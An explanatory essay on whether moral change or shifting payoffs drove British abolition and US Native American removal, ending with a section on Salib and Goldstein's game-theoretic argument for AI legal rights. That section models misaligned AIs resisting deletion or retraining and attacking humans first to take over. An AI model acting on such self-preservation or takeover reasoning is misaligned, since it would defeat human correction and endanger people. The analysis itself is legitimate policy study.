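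Britain had a lot to lose from abolition. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape report that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. West Indian sugar production was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income.

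### From the first petitions to emancipation

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but there was no real pressure to act before the 1780s. The historian Christopher Brown, interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes people who were horrified to learn about the slave trade but did nothing about it.

In 1787, campaigners founded a committee in London to end the slave trade, which they expected would eventually end slavery too. The next year, abolitionists sent Parliament 102 petitions. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the adult male population. The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the Lords shelved the bill. War with revolutionary France then made reform look dangerous, and the Commons narrowly rejected abolition six times between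 1795 and 1805. A new coalition government got abolition through Parliament in 1807. The Act barred British subjects from the slave trade and stopped imports of enslaved people into British colonies, but it did not free people already enslaved there.

Abolitionists had hoped that planters would treat their slaves better once they could no longer buy new ones. The planters didn't, so the abolitionists began a second campaign in 1823. History of Parliament's *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33* (2020) lists their opponents in Parliament, who included bankers, judges, a future admiral and a former governor of the Bank of England. These men fiercely resisted even gradual reform. In 1830 the abolitionists adopted full emancipation as their goal, and in May 1833 they delivered 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters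 in Britain.

The Act of 1833 ended slavery in name on 1 August 1834. It required former slaves to keep working for their old owners as "apprentices", in some cases until 1840, but apprenticeship ended in 1838 after another round of petitions. The owners received £20 million, about 5 percent of national income, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. *The British War on Slavery* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, defends the payment as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery, and notes that the government finished repaying the money it had borrowed only in 2015. Most abolitionists opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could own a person.

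### Had slavery stopped paying?

The best-known challenge to the moral explanation is *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) by the historian Eric Williams. Williams argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry and that Britain abandoned it once industry no longer needed it. In his account, the American War of Independence had disrupted the sugar islands' trade, their soil was wearing out, and foreign planters were selling sugar for less. Manufacturers who wanted to export worldwide had little reason to keep protecting expensive colonial sugar. Williams called the abolitionist campaign "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time".

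In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher replied that Britain had abandoned a growing business. According to his figures, as summarised in the New York Review of Books, the West Indian share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. Victories at sea had given Britain a chance to take over nearly the whole slave trade. Britain abolished its own trade instead, and over the next thirty-five years British West Indian sugar production fell by almost 25 percent while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent.

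Williams's decline thesis fits the dates poorly for 1807 but better for 1833, when many planters were in debt and few people in Britain wanted to buy Caribbean property. But the 1807 Act itself caused some of that trouble by cutting off the planters' supply of labour while Cuba and Brazil went on importing slaves. Kaufmann and Pape call the thesis discredited, though it has kept more support outside the specialist literature. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin describes the economic explanation as the general consensus of this century, although he puts more weight on a shift in public feeling.

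Williams's claim about industry has better support, although many economic historians thought that slavery played a relatively minor role in Britain's industrial development, as VoxEU's *Slavery and British Industrial Revolution* explains. In *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, Heblich, Redding and Voth (2022) used records of the compensation paid after 1833 to compare British districts with more and less slavery wealth. Places that were already prosperous might simply have bought more slaves, so they focused on differences in wealth caused by the weather. Bad weather at sea caused more captives to die on some crossings, which reduced the slavers' fortunes for reasons unrelated to their home districts. Districts that ended up with more slavery wealth had more cotton mills and fewer farm workers. Heblich and colleagues estimate that this wealth raised Britain's total income by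 about as much as a decade of economic growth.

This makes it harder to argue that Britain gave up something worthless. It doesn't settle whether twenty more years of slavery after 1833 would have been profitable, because a business can make a country rich and then decline.

Industrialists seem to have supported abolition out of genuine principle, though they also had little to lose from it. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) examined about 12,000 anti-slavery petitions and the votes of members of Parliament (MPs). Industrialising parishes petitioned more, and industrialist MPs were more likely to take the anti-slavery side in 1833. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30 percent of the MPs with merchant interests. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that industrialists expected to profit from abolition. Their views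 on free trade did not explain their votes, and textile manufacturers voted like other industrialists. Industrialist MPs also used more words about harm and fairness in their speeches, even in debates unrelated to slavery.

### The cost of suppressing the trade

After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain tried to make other countries end theirs. The navy patrolled the West African coast, at first with fewer than ten ships and by the late 1840s with about thirty. Slavers escaped by flying the flag of a country that did not let the British search its ships, so diplomats spent decades negotiating treaties that allowed searches. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there.

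Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and suppression cost Britain an average of about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They added up the yearly averages of eight kinds of loss.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Customs duties no longer collected | 0.08 |
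| Business lost in slaves and in goods for slavers | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to Britain's Caribbean colonies | 0.54 |
| Sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for shoppers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The items add up to 1.95. The difference from the published total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave that line out.

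More importantly, the government's own spending comes to only 0.14 percent of national income, less than the 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996, according to the same paper. Most of the rest is business that Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves and working new ones to death. Giving up those profits was still a sacrifice, but if the ships, money and workers were put to other profitable uses, Britain lost less than the table suggests. Some popular accounts overstate the cost much more. The historian Alan Lester discusses a newspaper column that falsely claimed the naval campaign cost more than Britain had ever earned from slaving.

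Kaufmann and Pape also count about 5,000 British deaths, mostly from disease, among sailors, soldiers and officials. A speaker for History Reclaimed, a group that defends Britain's historical record, puts the navy's casualties at just over 2,000. The two numbers may be compatible, since Kaufmann and Pape include army garrisons and inland expeditions.

These efforts achieved less than the campaigners had hoped. The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people, but Richards (2025), in *Bonds of freedom*, puts the number of people trafficked across the Atlantic after 1807 at about three million. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) cites an estimate that the navy stopped only about 10 percent of the traffic, and argues that the trade to Brazil ended largely because Brazil's own government became able and willing to enforce a ban.

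A government seeking a financial return would have withdrawn the African squadron. Some politicians wanted to do so, and Parliament voted on the question in 1850. Marginal Revolution reports that the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied the votes on the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported them. Ordinary supporters also knew that ending the slave trade could cost them money. When 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789, they said they expected to lose exports to Africa.

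### A minority that could decide elections

Kaufmann and Pape doubt that Britain as a whole cared enough to pay these costs. The abolitionists' core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who did not belong to the Church of England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s.

Planters harassed Dissenting missionaries in the colonies, while the established Church discriminated against Dissenters at home and owned slaves on Barbados. Dissenters regarded all this as one system of corruption, and many believed that God would punish England for it. Sympathy with Africans was not their main motive; they knew little about African cultures and did not respect them. Fear of divine punishment looks a little like fear of a sanction, but no human court imposed this punishment, and the fear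 moved only people who already believed that slavery was a sin.

In 1807, when few Dissenters could vote, Parliament abolished the slave trade partly because abolition was popular and threatened the ruling class less than other reforms did. Electoral reform, for example, would have cost many members of the landowning Parliament their seats, while ending the slave trade would not.

The Reform Act of 1832 gave the Dissenters more electoral power by extending the vote to more of the urban middle class. Dissenters now made up about 21 percent of the electorate, and between 1835 and 1857 the two main parties were never more than 16 points apart, so the Dissenters could decide an election by changing sides. Kaufmann and Pape call the outcome a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade support for each other's projects, but the abolitionists agreed on little except slavery and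 had nothing to trade. A party that wanted their support had to accept their policy and its costs. In 1841 the Whig government proposed to end the tax advantage of colonial sugar, which would have let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and it fell.

The Dissenters believed slavery was wrong, and the electoral system gave everyone who wanted to govern an incentive to act on that belief. Even a cabinet minister who cared nothing about slavery could therefore have good reason to send ships to Africa to suppress the slave trade. Politicians would have had nothing to respond to if the Dissenters had lacked this conviction, but without the vote, the Dissenters might have spent another generation petitioning.

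Figueroa and Fouka found that support for abolition in an MP's constituency did not seem to influence how he voted on slavery in 1833, which fits this account poorly. The Dissenters may have contributed more by helping the Whigs win an enormous majority in the 1832 election than by pressing individual MPs.

### Revolts and the price of keeping slaves

Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, revolted in August 1791, before Britain had abolished either the slave trade or slavery. Britain sent an army there in 1793, hoping to take the colony and preserve slavery, and withdrew in 1798 after losing thousands of soldiers, mostly to disease. France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon set out to restore it in 1802. His troops succeeded in Guadeloupe but lost to an army of former slaves in Saint-Domingue, which became independent as Haiti in 1804. The same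 French government wanted slavery in both colonies, but could not restore it in Saint-Domingue because its army was defeated.

The Haitian Revolution had a mixed effect on British abolition. It showed slaveholders what a revolt could do. But it also frightened conservatives out of supporting reform in the 1790s, and it removed the British planters' greatest competitor, which made their slaves more profitable.

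Later revolts directly damaged British property. Thousands of people rose in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, in 1823, and far more in Jamaica in 1831–32. The rebels mostly destroyed buildings and machinery and seldom attacked white people. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, argues that these revolts changed the financial calculation for slave owners living in Britain. For example, an owner who values a slave at £50 would refuse a government payment of £40 to free him. If a revolt burns the sugar works and makes another revolt likely, the slave may be worth only £30 to the owner, who would then gain by accepting. In Jamaica, slave prices and exports did fall after a large revolt, while spending on soldiers and police rose. In the models of labour coercion discussed earlier, the revolts would count as an increase in the cost of guns.

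To see whether this affected Parliament, Leon-Ablan compared 192 boroughs in England and Wales. Boroughs where more residents owned slaves in colonies that had revolts were more likely to have an MP who sided with the abolitionists in 1833. He estimates that the revolts added 37 to 43 votes.

The study is still a draft, and the result is less secure than that number suggests. The estimated effect of owning slaves in St Vincent, which had no large revolt in these years, was about as large as the effect for Jamaica, though less precise. The votes were also about the terms of abolition, because the main bill passed its second reading unopposed. Figueroa and Fouka count support for low compensation as the anti-slavery position in such votes, but an owner who hoped to be bought out would want high compensation.

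The revolts may have appealed to Britons' consciences as much as to their financial interests. After the Jamaican revolt, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people, burned Methodist and Baptist churches and tried to court-martial two missionaries. In the History Today exchange, Walvin writes that Britons came to see such repression as the persecution of fellow Christians. Enslaved people also protested without violence. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article in the *American Historical Review*, describes how they used new protective laws to bring complaints against owners and overseers. By the 1820s they were petitioning colonial magistrates publicly and in groups.

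### Why the United States needed a war

American abolitionists read the same Bible as British abolitionists and exchanged letters and pamphlets with them, but faced a much stronger opponent. The United States had almost four million enslaved people in 1860. The economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated in 1958 that owning slaves had paid about as well as other investments, and later research has generally found that slavery was profitable up to the Civil War.

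American slaveholders were also far better placed to defend slavery than British planters were. In 1833, the planters had between twelve and nineteen dependable supporters in the House of Commons. American slaveholders dominated the governments of fifteen states. Abolition required a constitutional amendment approved by three-quarters of the states, so the slave states could block it as long as they stayed united. No religious minority could have overcome their opposition by swinging a close election. When Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise only to stop slavery from spreading, eleven states left the Union, and it took a war that killed more than 600,000 people to free the slaves.

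Abolition faced obstacles besides profit. Early in the Civil War, Lincoln proposed to pay slaveholders in Delaware, a state that had stayed in the Union and had fewer than 1,800 slaves. Its legislators refused, though little money was at stake, and many white people there feared racial equality more than they wanted compensation. However, Leon-Ablan cites Masera and Rosenberg (2023), who show that support for slavery declined in parts of the South that lost their advantage in growing cotton.

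### The three tests applied to abolition

The sugar duties show that payoffs affected the British public's stance on slave-grown sugar. From 1835 to 1846, protecting colonial sugar from slave-grown competition cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. They put up with this until 1846, when Parliament gave way to popular demand for cheaper sugar and began to equalise the duties. Brazil and Cuba then produced more sugar and bought more slaves to grow it, so British shoppers were helping to finance the slave trade while Britain paid for warships to stop it.

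The Act of 1807 is the best evidence in any of the cases so far of a change in values without a matching change in payoffs. Britain gave up the slave trade while it was flourishing, and kept to abolition after its rivals had taken over the business. But the costs fell unevenly. Most of the MPs who voted for abolition owned no slaves, and in 1833 they compensated slave owners with taxes paid largely by people who couldn't vote, which working-class radicals complained about. There is a stronger case that the Sheffield cutlers and the Dissenting shopkeepers who paid more for sugar acted against their own interests.

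Most slaveholders did not change their minds about slavery. They fought abolition in Parliament until they were losing, then bargained over compensation. Where enforcement was weak, those who had profited from slavery continued to do so. Some British slave traders kept operating under foreign flags after 1807. In the colonies, the apprenticeship system left former owners in charge of people who were legally no longer slaves, and the owners treated them no better than before. Even officials charged with ending the trade did not always respect the freedom of the people they rescued. Blackburn notes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that Africans whom the navy handed over to the Spanish or Brazilian authorities became a kind of state property, in a position little better than slavery.

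## The United States and Native American nations

In the spring of 1830, as British abolitionists were turning to full emancipation, campaigners in the northern United States were petitioning Congress to stop a bill that would help President Andrew Jackson move the Native American peoples east of the Mississippi to land west of it. They lost by five votes in the House of Representatives. By the end of the decade, the government had driven out most of the large southern nations, with which it had made treaties for forty years.

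At first, the United States bought land from Native nations. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, describe a new republic with little money, hardly any army and a fear of invasion from Canada. Native nations fought well and could ally with European powers. By 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying their land was cheaper than seizing it. A law of that year let Native nations transfer land only through a public treaty with the United States. This protected them from private swindlers, but it also left them with a single legal buyer, which weakened their bargaining position.

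In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote that settlers who intruded on Native land could start a war that would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders "as being more just and less expensive". Moral and financial reasons favored the same policy at the time, so we can't tell from his letter which mattered more. Seizing land became much less expensive over the next forty years.

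### When settlers bought land and when they fought for it

*Raid or Trade?* (1994), by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, models how settlers and a Native nation deal with competing claims to a piece of land. Each side decides whether to press its claim or give way. If both press, they negotiate or fight, depending on what each expects to win and what fighting would cost. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, tribes often seemed inclined to give way at first, and when they didn't, the two sides usually negotiated an exchange.

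An example shows how cheaper fighting can lead to war. Suppose some land is worth 100 to settlers and 100 to the nation living on it. The settlers would win a fight with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost them 30 and the nation 20. The settlers can expect 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50 from fighting, so they would pay up to 50 for the land instead. The nation can expect 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so it should accept any price. But suppose the nation overestimates its probability of winning as 0.5. It then expects 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 and will not sell for less. The two sides can still agree on a price between 30 and 50, which is at most half of what the land is worth to the nation.

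Now suppose Congress sends an army that pays 25 of the settlers' costs. The settlers expect 75 from fighting and will pay at most 25. The nation still wants 30, so the two sides fight. The war costs 50 in total, as before, but taxpayers elsewhere now pay half of it, and the settlers have no reason to take that half into account.

Before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias, but the war created a standing army that could fight for them, according to a summary quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Anderson later argued that the army also had its own reasons to fight. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, he claims that wars became more common after the Civil War because a standing army needed someone to fight.

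Anderson and McChesney compared the number of treaties and battles in each decade. From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles, but over the next thirty years battles outnumbered treaties. The shift roughly coincides with the arrival of the standing army. But the frontier had also moved west, so the early and late figures mostly describe different peoples. Soldiers also reported their battles, whereas settlers who attacked a village often had reason not to report it, so the early decades may look more peaceful than they were.

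A more serious problem with counting treaties and battles is that a treaty counts as trade even if the weaker side signed it under threat. Carlos and colleagues follow the legal historian Stuart Banner in placing land deals on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft. The agreements that removed the southern nations in the 1830s were all treaties, so the count overstates how much of the land transfer in that decade was trade.

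### How the treaties changed

The political scientist Arthur Spirling used the wording of about 600 treaties and later agreements, signed between 1784 and 1911, to try to measure how harsh they were. He summarises the study in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014). A computer placed documents with similar wording near each other on a scale, and Spirling used well-known examples to work out which end was harsher. Words such as "peace" and "friendship" were typical of the milder documents, and "relinquish" and "reservation" of the harsher ones.

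Historians had regarded 1871 as a possible turning point, because Congress ended the president's power to make treaties with tribes that year. Spirling found that this change made little difference to the terms of agreements. The terms had already become harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He concluded that particular institutions matter little when a weaker party faces overwhelming power.

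His evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The reform of 1871 changed which American politicians handled the agreements. It didn't give the tribes a vote, an ally or a court that could protect them, so it can't show what those would have achieved.

Wording is also an imperfect guide to terms, since a politely written treaty can hide a fraud or a very low price. But prices seem to have followed the same pattern. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land. An article from the Independent Institute puts total payments for Native land at some $800 million by the twentieth century, or about 42 cents for each of the roughly 1.9 billion acres in the contiguous United States. In 1832 the government charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land, although it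 had to survey the land first and could not sell all of it.

Tribes were in a weak position to bargain with the United States in the 1820s because the War of 1812 had ended, Spain had given up Florida, and they could no longer expect much help from a European power. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a buyer's market after 1812, in which American negotiators often obtained consent through fraud or duress. Treaty terms worsened for tribes well before battles became more common than treaties. This fits the bargaining model, in which a side that loses power can keep the peace by accepting worse terms.

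Carlos and colleagues also examined when Native nations ceded land in 1,855 present-day counties between 1790 and 1871. A nation was more likely to cede land in a given decade if even a few settlers lived in the neighbouring county. Settlers' demand for land made Native owners more likely to lose it, whereas it should have made them richer if the law had protected their ownership. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a higher sugar price makes a planter threaten his workers more.

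Native nations could lose their land even when they agreed to American terms. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved 8.5 million for themselves. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that the reservations included mineral land, and that the whole army could not have kept white miners out once mining there paid better than elsewhere.

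Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, estimated that tribal land in the contiguous United States has shrunk by 93.9 percent, from about 7.0 million square kilometres where tribes had a documented presence to about 0.43 million of recognised tribal land today. If land that several tribes used is counted once for each tribe, the loss is 98.9 percent. Of the tribes in the historical record, 42.1 percent have no recognised land today.

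These percentages are less precise than they look, though no plausible correction would make the loss small. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as historical land if a tribe had any territory in it, but they measured present-day land much more finely, which exaggerates the loss. Gaps in the historical record have the opposite effect, because the count misses some land that tribes once held. The figures also don't distinguish land that tribes sold willingly from land they lost through fraud or war.

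### The removal of the Cherokee

Barnett argues that the usual barrier to trade between very unequal groups is a lack of coordination, as with people and mosquitoes. The Cherokee of Georgia and the neighbouring states, however, could coordinate with their white neighbours. In 1827 the Cherokee adopted a written constitution with an elected legislature and courts, and the next year they began publishing a newspaper in Cherokee and English. They produced more food than they needed and traded with their neighbours, and some of them owned slaves, as white planters did. Cherokee soldiers had fought under Jackson against a faction of the Creek nation in 1814.

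The federal government had made conflicting promises about Cherokee land in Georgia. *Congress and the Political Economy of the Indian Removal Act* (Jenkins and Gray, 2023) explains that in 1802 the government promised Georgia that it would end Native ownership of land in the state, although its treaties recognised Cherokee territory. It could keep both promises only if the Cherokee agreed to sell, and they refused.

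In the winter of 1826–27, southern members of Congress devised a way round this refusal. The states would extend their laws over Native land, and the tribes would have few rights under them. Georgia added Cherokee land to its counties in 1828 and then declared that Cherokee laws would be void from June 1830. After prospectors found gold in 1829, many more white people moved in.

Jackson told Congress in December 1829 that emigration "should be voluntary", but that anyone who stayed would have to obey state law. Georgia's laws made it worse for the Cherokee to refuse to leave, as guns make it worse for workers to refuse an employer's terms in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

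Religious groups, often Quakers, and missionaries such as Jeremiah Evarts opposed removal. Women, who could not vote, organised many of the petitions against it, almost all of which came from free states. In the Senate, Theodore Frelinghuysen of New Jersey spoke for six hours over three days about the tribes' right to their homelands and the treaties that removal would break. The Senate still passed the removal bill by 28 votes to 19.

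Jackson's supporters held about 64 percent of the seats in the House, but many hesitated to support the removal bill. Joseph Hemphill, a Jacksonian from Pennsylvania, proposed sending three neutral commissioners to ask the nations whether they wanted to move, which would have delayed removal by up to a year. The Speaker, Andrew Stevenson, broke three ties on procedural votes in the bill's favour. On 26 May 1830, the House passed it by 102 votes to 97. The Constitution counted three-fifths of enslaved people in apportioning the House, which gave the slave states about twenty extra seats, more than the bill's five-vote margin.

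The vote doesn't measure how many members cared about the Cherokee. Jenkins and Gray found that a representative's voting record on other issues predicted his vote on removal better than his party, his state's position on slavery or the petitions he had received. They call this record ideology, but it could reflect dislike of Jackson as easily as concern for Native rights. Northerners also had little to lose by opposing removal, since the land would mostly go to southern cotton planters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, many southerners thought it hypocritical of northerners to object after overrunning the Native peoples in their own region.

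Some voters did punish representatives who supported removal. Representatives who voted for the bill lost votes at the next election in districts where Jackson had won about 55 percent of the vote or less in 1828. British Dissenters had put similar pressure on politicians who defended slavery, but the American voters acted after the bill had become law, and voters in strongly pro-Jackson districts did not punish their representatives.

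Supporters of removal also made moral arguments. Wilson Lumpkin of Georgia told the House that only removal could save the southern tribes from extermination. According to Teach US History's *Andrew Jackson and Indian Removal*, Jackson acknowledged that the disappearance of whole nations was sad, but said that "true philanthropy reconciles the mind to these vicissitudes". Macmillan's *Indian Removal* adds that many white people who sympathised with Native Americans favoured resettlement to protect them from alcohol and financial exploitation. Senator John Forsyth of Georgia was more openly contemptuous and called the tribes "useless and burthensome".

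### The Supreme Court and the expulsion

The Cherokee sued Georgia in the Supreme Court. In 1831 the Court held that they were a "domestic dependent nation", not a foreign state, and so could not bring the suit there. The next year it heard the case of Samuel Worcester, a missionary whom Georgia had imprisoned for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. The Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia kept Worcester in prison until January 1833, and President Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokee from the state.

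In December 1835, federal negotiators signed the Treaty of New Echota with a minority of Cherokee who were willing to leave. The nation's elected leaders rejected it, but the Senate ratified it in 1836 by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the remaining Cherokee and sent them to what is now Oklahoma. Perhaps 4,000 of the roughly 16,000 people died.

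In an excerpt on Perlego, Banner writes that the US government went to considerable trouble to obtain signatures on treaties in which tribes supposedly agreed to leave. Russia's referendums in occupied Ukraine served a similar purpose.

### Why nobody enforced the Cherokee's rights

The institutional explanation is that the Cherokee had legal rights but no means of enforcing them. The Supreme Court had no soldiers, and the president, who commanded the army, wanted the Cherokee to leave. Georgia elected members of Congress, while the Cherokee elected none, and no foreign power was likely to help them. On this view, the Cherokee would have been much safer with their own state and senators, even if white Americans' opinions had stayed the same.

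American officials sometimes protected Native American land to avoid war, even when they despised the people who lived there. In 1816 Secretary of War William Crawford ordered military commanders not to tolerate squatters on the land of friendly tribes, and the same order called those tribes "savage neighbors".

The moral explanation is that the United States could have enforced the Supreme Court's ruling in Worcester v. Georgia but chose not to, because the people in power did not value Cherokee rights. In December 1832, nine months after the ruling, Jackson threatened to use force against South Carolina when it refused to let federal tariffs be collected, which shows that he was willing to make a state obey federal law when he cared about the outcome.

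However, Jackson may have cared about the tariff for selfish reasons. Tariffs supplied most of the government's income, whereas defending the Cherokee would have lost him support in the South. The contrast shows that Jackson had the means of enforcement, but not whether prejudice or political interest kept him from using them for the Cherokee.

If three representatives had switched sides in 1830, the Removal Act would have failed. The historian Claudio Saunt, whom Jenkins and Gray quote, imagines that a delay might have lasted until the financial panic of 1837 and then the growing conflict over slavery, leaving Native nations on their land into the 1850s. Jenkins and Gray think this would have required too many unlikely events. Georgia's laws would still have applied, and settlers and speculators were already taking land. Even without the Act, protecting the Cherokee would have required a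 government willing to use force against its own citizens for years.

Both explanations are partly right. Prejudice made it easier for Americans to take the land, but it can't explain why they took it when they did, since earlier officials with similar prejudices had bought land and evicted squatters. Native nations' loss of allies and the growth in settler numbers explain the timing better. By then, the Cherokee's safety depended on white voters and officials giving up valuable land for their sake, and too few were willing to do so.

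### The three tests applied to Native American nations

Treaty terms worsened as the United States became more powerful, which is strong evidence for the institutional answer. The value of the land mattered too. Michigan's Native communities refused to move west in 1838, and only 651 of at least 7,600 people ever did. Carlos and colleagues suggest that they resisted more successfully than other Native communities because settlers wanted their land less than land in places such as Georgia.

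But the United States gained power over several decades, and racial attitudes may have hardened in the same period. A sudden change in policy also suggests that leaders' values mattered. Earlier presidents had pressed tribes to move without forcing them. Jackson took office in March 1829 and gave the southern nations an ultimatum that December, though the United States was hardly stronger than it had been a year before. As with the business-school managers, a new leader behaved differently under much the same conditions. However, Georgia had begun extending its authority over Cherokee land before Jackson took office, so any president would have faced a harder choice than his predecessors.

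Some people acted on moral values against their own interests. Worcester and another missionary, Elizur Butler, stayed in prison when they could have gone free by swearing an oath to Georgia. Party leaders made the removal bill a question of loyalty, but it got only 102 votes in the House, where Jackson's party held about 136 seats. Many of the party's members who did not vote for it were also under pressure from their constituents, so conviction may not have been their only reason.

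When enforcement was weak, settlers took land quickly. In 1807 Congress had authorised the army to remove squatters, but the army rarely did. After Alabama extended its laws over the Creeks, squatters and speculators moved onto their land and cheated individual owners. The Creek chiefs expected no help from state or federal courts, and in March 1832 they signed away all their land east of the Mississippi. From 1830 Congress passed laws that let squatters on public land buy it at the minimum price before anyone else could bid. Few of these settlers can have regarded the treaties as morally binding, since they broke them as soon as it was safe and profitable.

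## Legal rights for AI systems as a way to keep peace

Treaties and a Supreme Court ruling did not protect the Cherokee from a stronger group that wanted their land. Supporters of legal rights for AI systems want to act earlier, by having humans grant the rights now, while humans write the laws and are still the stronger party. They expect that both sides would then profit so much from dealing with each other that neither would want to fight, even if AI systems later became stronger.

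Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this idea as a game between humans and AIs. Their model concerns AIs that are at least partly misaligned, can anticipate what others will do, and are very roughly as capable as people. Humans can switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might need nothing from humans and face no threat from them.

### Why each side would attack first

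Under present law, an AI system is the property of the company that made it. The company wants everything the system can produce, so any effort the system spends on its own goals is a loss. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent. A replacement with an overlap of 80 percent is worth much more, so the owner will want to delete or retrain the first one. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Because governments would help the owner, it also has reason to treat humans in general as opponents. The company gains from deleting or retraining the AI, but everyone shares the risk that it retaliates.

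The table shows what each side gets, in invented units. An attack by humans includes shutting down or retraining the AIs. An attack by AIs is anything that would permanently stop humans from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

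If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, since they already expect humans to delete them.

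Only the order of the numbers matters, but that order assumes that striking first brings an advantage and that the winner can remove the loser for good. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it a demanding test for any remedy.

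### Why a right not to be harmed would change little

One remedy would be to protect AIs from the worst treatment, as anti-cruelty laws protect animals. The law might forbid humans to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, while still letting owners decide what it works on. In the game, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it would then get 1,500 instead of 0, and humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The result is peace, because the AIs prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But humans would be less safe if they became kinder and stopped exploiting the AIs, because the AIs could then get 5,000 by attacking.

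This peace also depends on the exact numbers. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, perhaps because fighting destroys more. Humans can then divide only 3,999 between themselves and the AIs. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation. Together they need more than 4,000, so no protection of this kind can satisfy both.

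A more general weakness is that humans must give something up for every improvement in the AIs' treatment. An AI would expect humans to withdraw the protection when it became too burdensome, or to attack before the AIs grew too strong, which is the commitment problem in Fearon's model. Salib and Goldstein add that humans have a poor record of granting rights out of kindness when doing so requires sacrifice, citing factory farming. Britain's abolition of the slave trade is a counterexample, but abolition had committed supporters who regarded slavery as a sin and later gained enough votes to influence elections. No comparable bloc of voters yet has such a strong moral objection to deleting AI software.

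### How small trades could make peace pay

Contracts can make both sides better off, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity. Salib and Goldstein start with an ordinary sale. Without enforcement, the buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and the seller does best by taking the money without delivering, so they don't trade and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court would make a cheat pay damages, both keep the bargain and each gets 3.

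Humans and AIs could not use a contract to prevent a war between them, because after the war there might be no court left to hear the case. But they could make billions of small contracts. Someone who owns computers might let an AI use some of them for its own projects in return for a vaccine design, and if either side cheated, the other could sue. AIs would also need the right to own property, or anyone could take their earnings, and the right to sue for harm. To support the right to sue for harm, Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent because it could extort or confiscate their wealth. Even with contracts, these merchants were not safe to deal with, and foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

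Each trade in the model gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Since an attack ends all trade, a side that expects to keep trading long enough prefers peace.

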